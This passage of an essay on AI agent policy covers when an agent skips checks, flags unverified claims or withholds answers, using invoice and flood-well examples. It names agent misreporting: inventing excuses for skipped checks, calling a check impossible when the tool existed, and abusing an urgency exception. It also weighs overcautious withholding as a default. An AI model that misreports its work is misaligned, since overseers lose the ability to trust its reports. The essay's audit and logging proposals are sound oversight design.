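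However, she may choose badly if she has never seen a file rejected. An operator that pays for the computing may set a low budget and leave users to deal with the errors. Most users will probably never change the setting, so whoever chooses the default will decide most cases. OpenAI warns that asking a user to approve trivial actions can train her to approve everything, so the default shouldn't prompt her about every small check.

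### Recording what the agent skipped

A record makes excuses easier to detect. For each skipped check that might have mattered, the agent would note the claim, the check, the reason for skipping it, and its estimates of the chance and cost of an error. One entry might read: "I did not ask the supplier to confirm the file format because a reply would have taken two days. I estimate a 2 percent chance of error and a £2,000 loss if the file is rejected."

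Any single estimate is hard to dispute, but a company can test many of them together. Suppose the agent estimated a 2 percent chance of error for each of several hundred claims it didn't check, and an employee later checks fifty of them at random. If the estimates are right, she should find about one error, and the chance of finding five or more is about three in a thousand. If she finds that many, the company should stop trusting the agent's estimates for claims of that kind and require more checks.

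For this to work, the agent must write down its estimates before anyone knows the outcome. The software around the agent should also log which tools it had and which it used, so that the agent can't report a check as impossible when the tool was available. The agent could still invent a plausible reason afterwards for skipping a check it never considered.

The full record doesn't belong in the user's report, where it would bury the flags she needs. OpenAI recommends summarising the main points first and offering a more detailed record on request. Keeping a separate record may also help with the pressure to remove caveats, because a developer can shorten the report without losing the information. OpenAI, for example, updated one of its models in March 2026 partly to reduce unnecessary caveats, after feedback from users.

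Some reports have no room for a flag, such as when a program accepts only code from the agent, with no comments around it. In such a case, OpenAI approves an answer that makes the requested edit and leaves a likely bug in place without mentioning it. A separate record would give the agent somewhere to report the bug, but it would help only if a person read the record before using the code.

### The invoices under the mixed policy

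The agent runs the one-minute test without estimating anything, because the test is available and well within the limit. It only has to check first that the test won't email real customers.

For the supplier's format, suppose a rejected file would cost £2,000. This is below the company's £10,000 limit for severe harm, so the office manager's settings apply. Asking the supplier would cost more than her £50 budget, so the agent flags the format as unverified, gives her the number of the accounts desk and records why it didn't ask.

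If a rejected file would cost £20,000 and she can't check in time, the rule on severe harm applies, so the agent must get an answer or hold the file back. If the file is due tonight and the accounts desk has closed, the company sends the order on paper for £500. The cost model also favours paper at a 10 percent chance of rejection, because the expected loss from sending the file is £2,000. If the agent raises the question in the morning instead, she can phone the supplier, and a flag is enough.

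The policy works less well just below the limit. Suppose a rejected file would cost £9,000 and is due tonight. The expected loss from sending it is £900, so the paper order would be better. But the rule on severe harm doesn't apply, and the office manager may have chosen a setting that lets the agent send the file with a flag. A lower limit would prevent this loss but cause more needless paper orders. Any fixed limit involves this trade-off, so the company should adjust it as it learns how often files are rejected.

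### A well after a flood

The rule on severe harm sometimes gives a doubtful result. Suppose a flood has cut off a village, and a resident asks an agent on her laptop whether her well water is safe to drink if she boils it. A wrong answer could make her seriously ill. The agent has no internet connection, and she can't test the water or call anyone. Because neither of them can check the answer, the rule requires the agent to withhold it.

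That seems wrong. Withholding protected the company from a rejected file because the company could send the order on paper. The resident has to drink something, and without an answer she will have to guess. The agent can tell her that boiling kills germs but doesn't remove fuel or pesticides, that she should use any bottled water first, and that it can't look up local advice. She can't verify this, but it probably makes her safer.

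OpenAI's general principles also conflict here. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but it also tells models to do nothing when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Doing nothing is a good default when it leaves people no worse off, but either silence or a wrong answer may harm a person who has no safe water.

The policy therefore needs an exception for cases where withholding an answer could also do severe harm. But an agent could misuse this exception too, avoiding a check by claiming that its user needs the answer urgently. The company could limit the exception to cases where the log shows that no check was possible and where only the person receiving the answer is at risk. The resident's case meets both conditions. The invoicing agent's case would not qualify, because the supplier could also lose money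 and never sees the flag.
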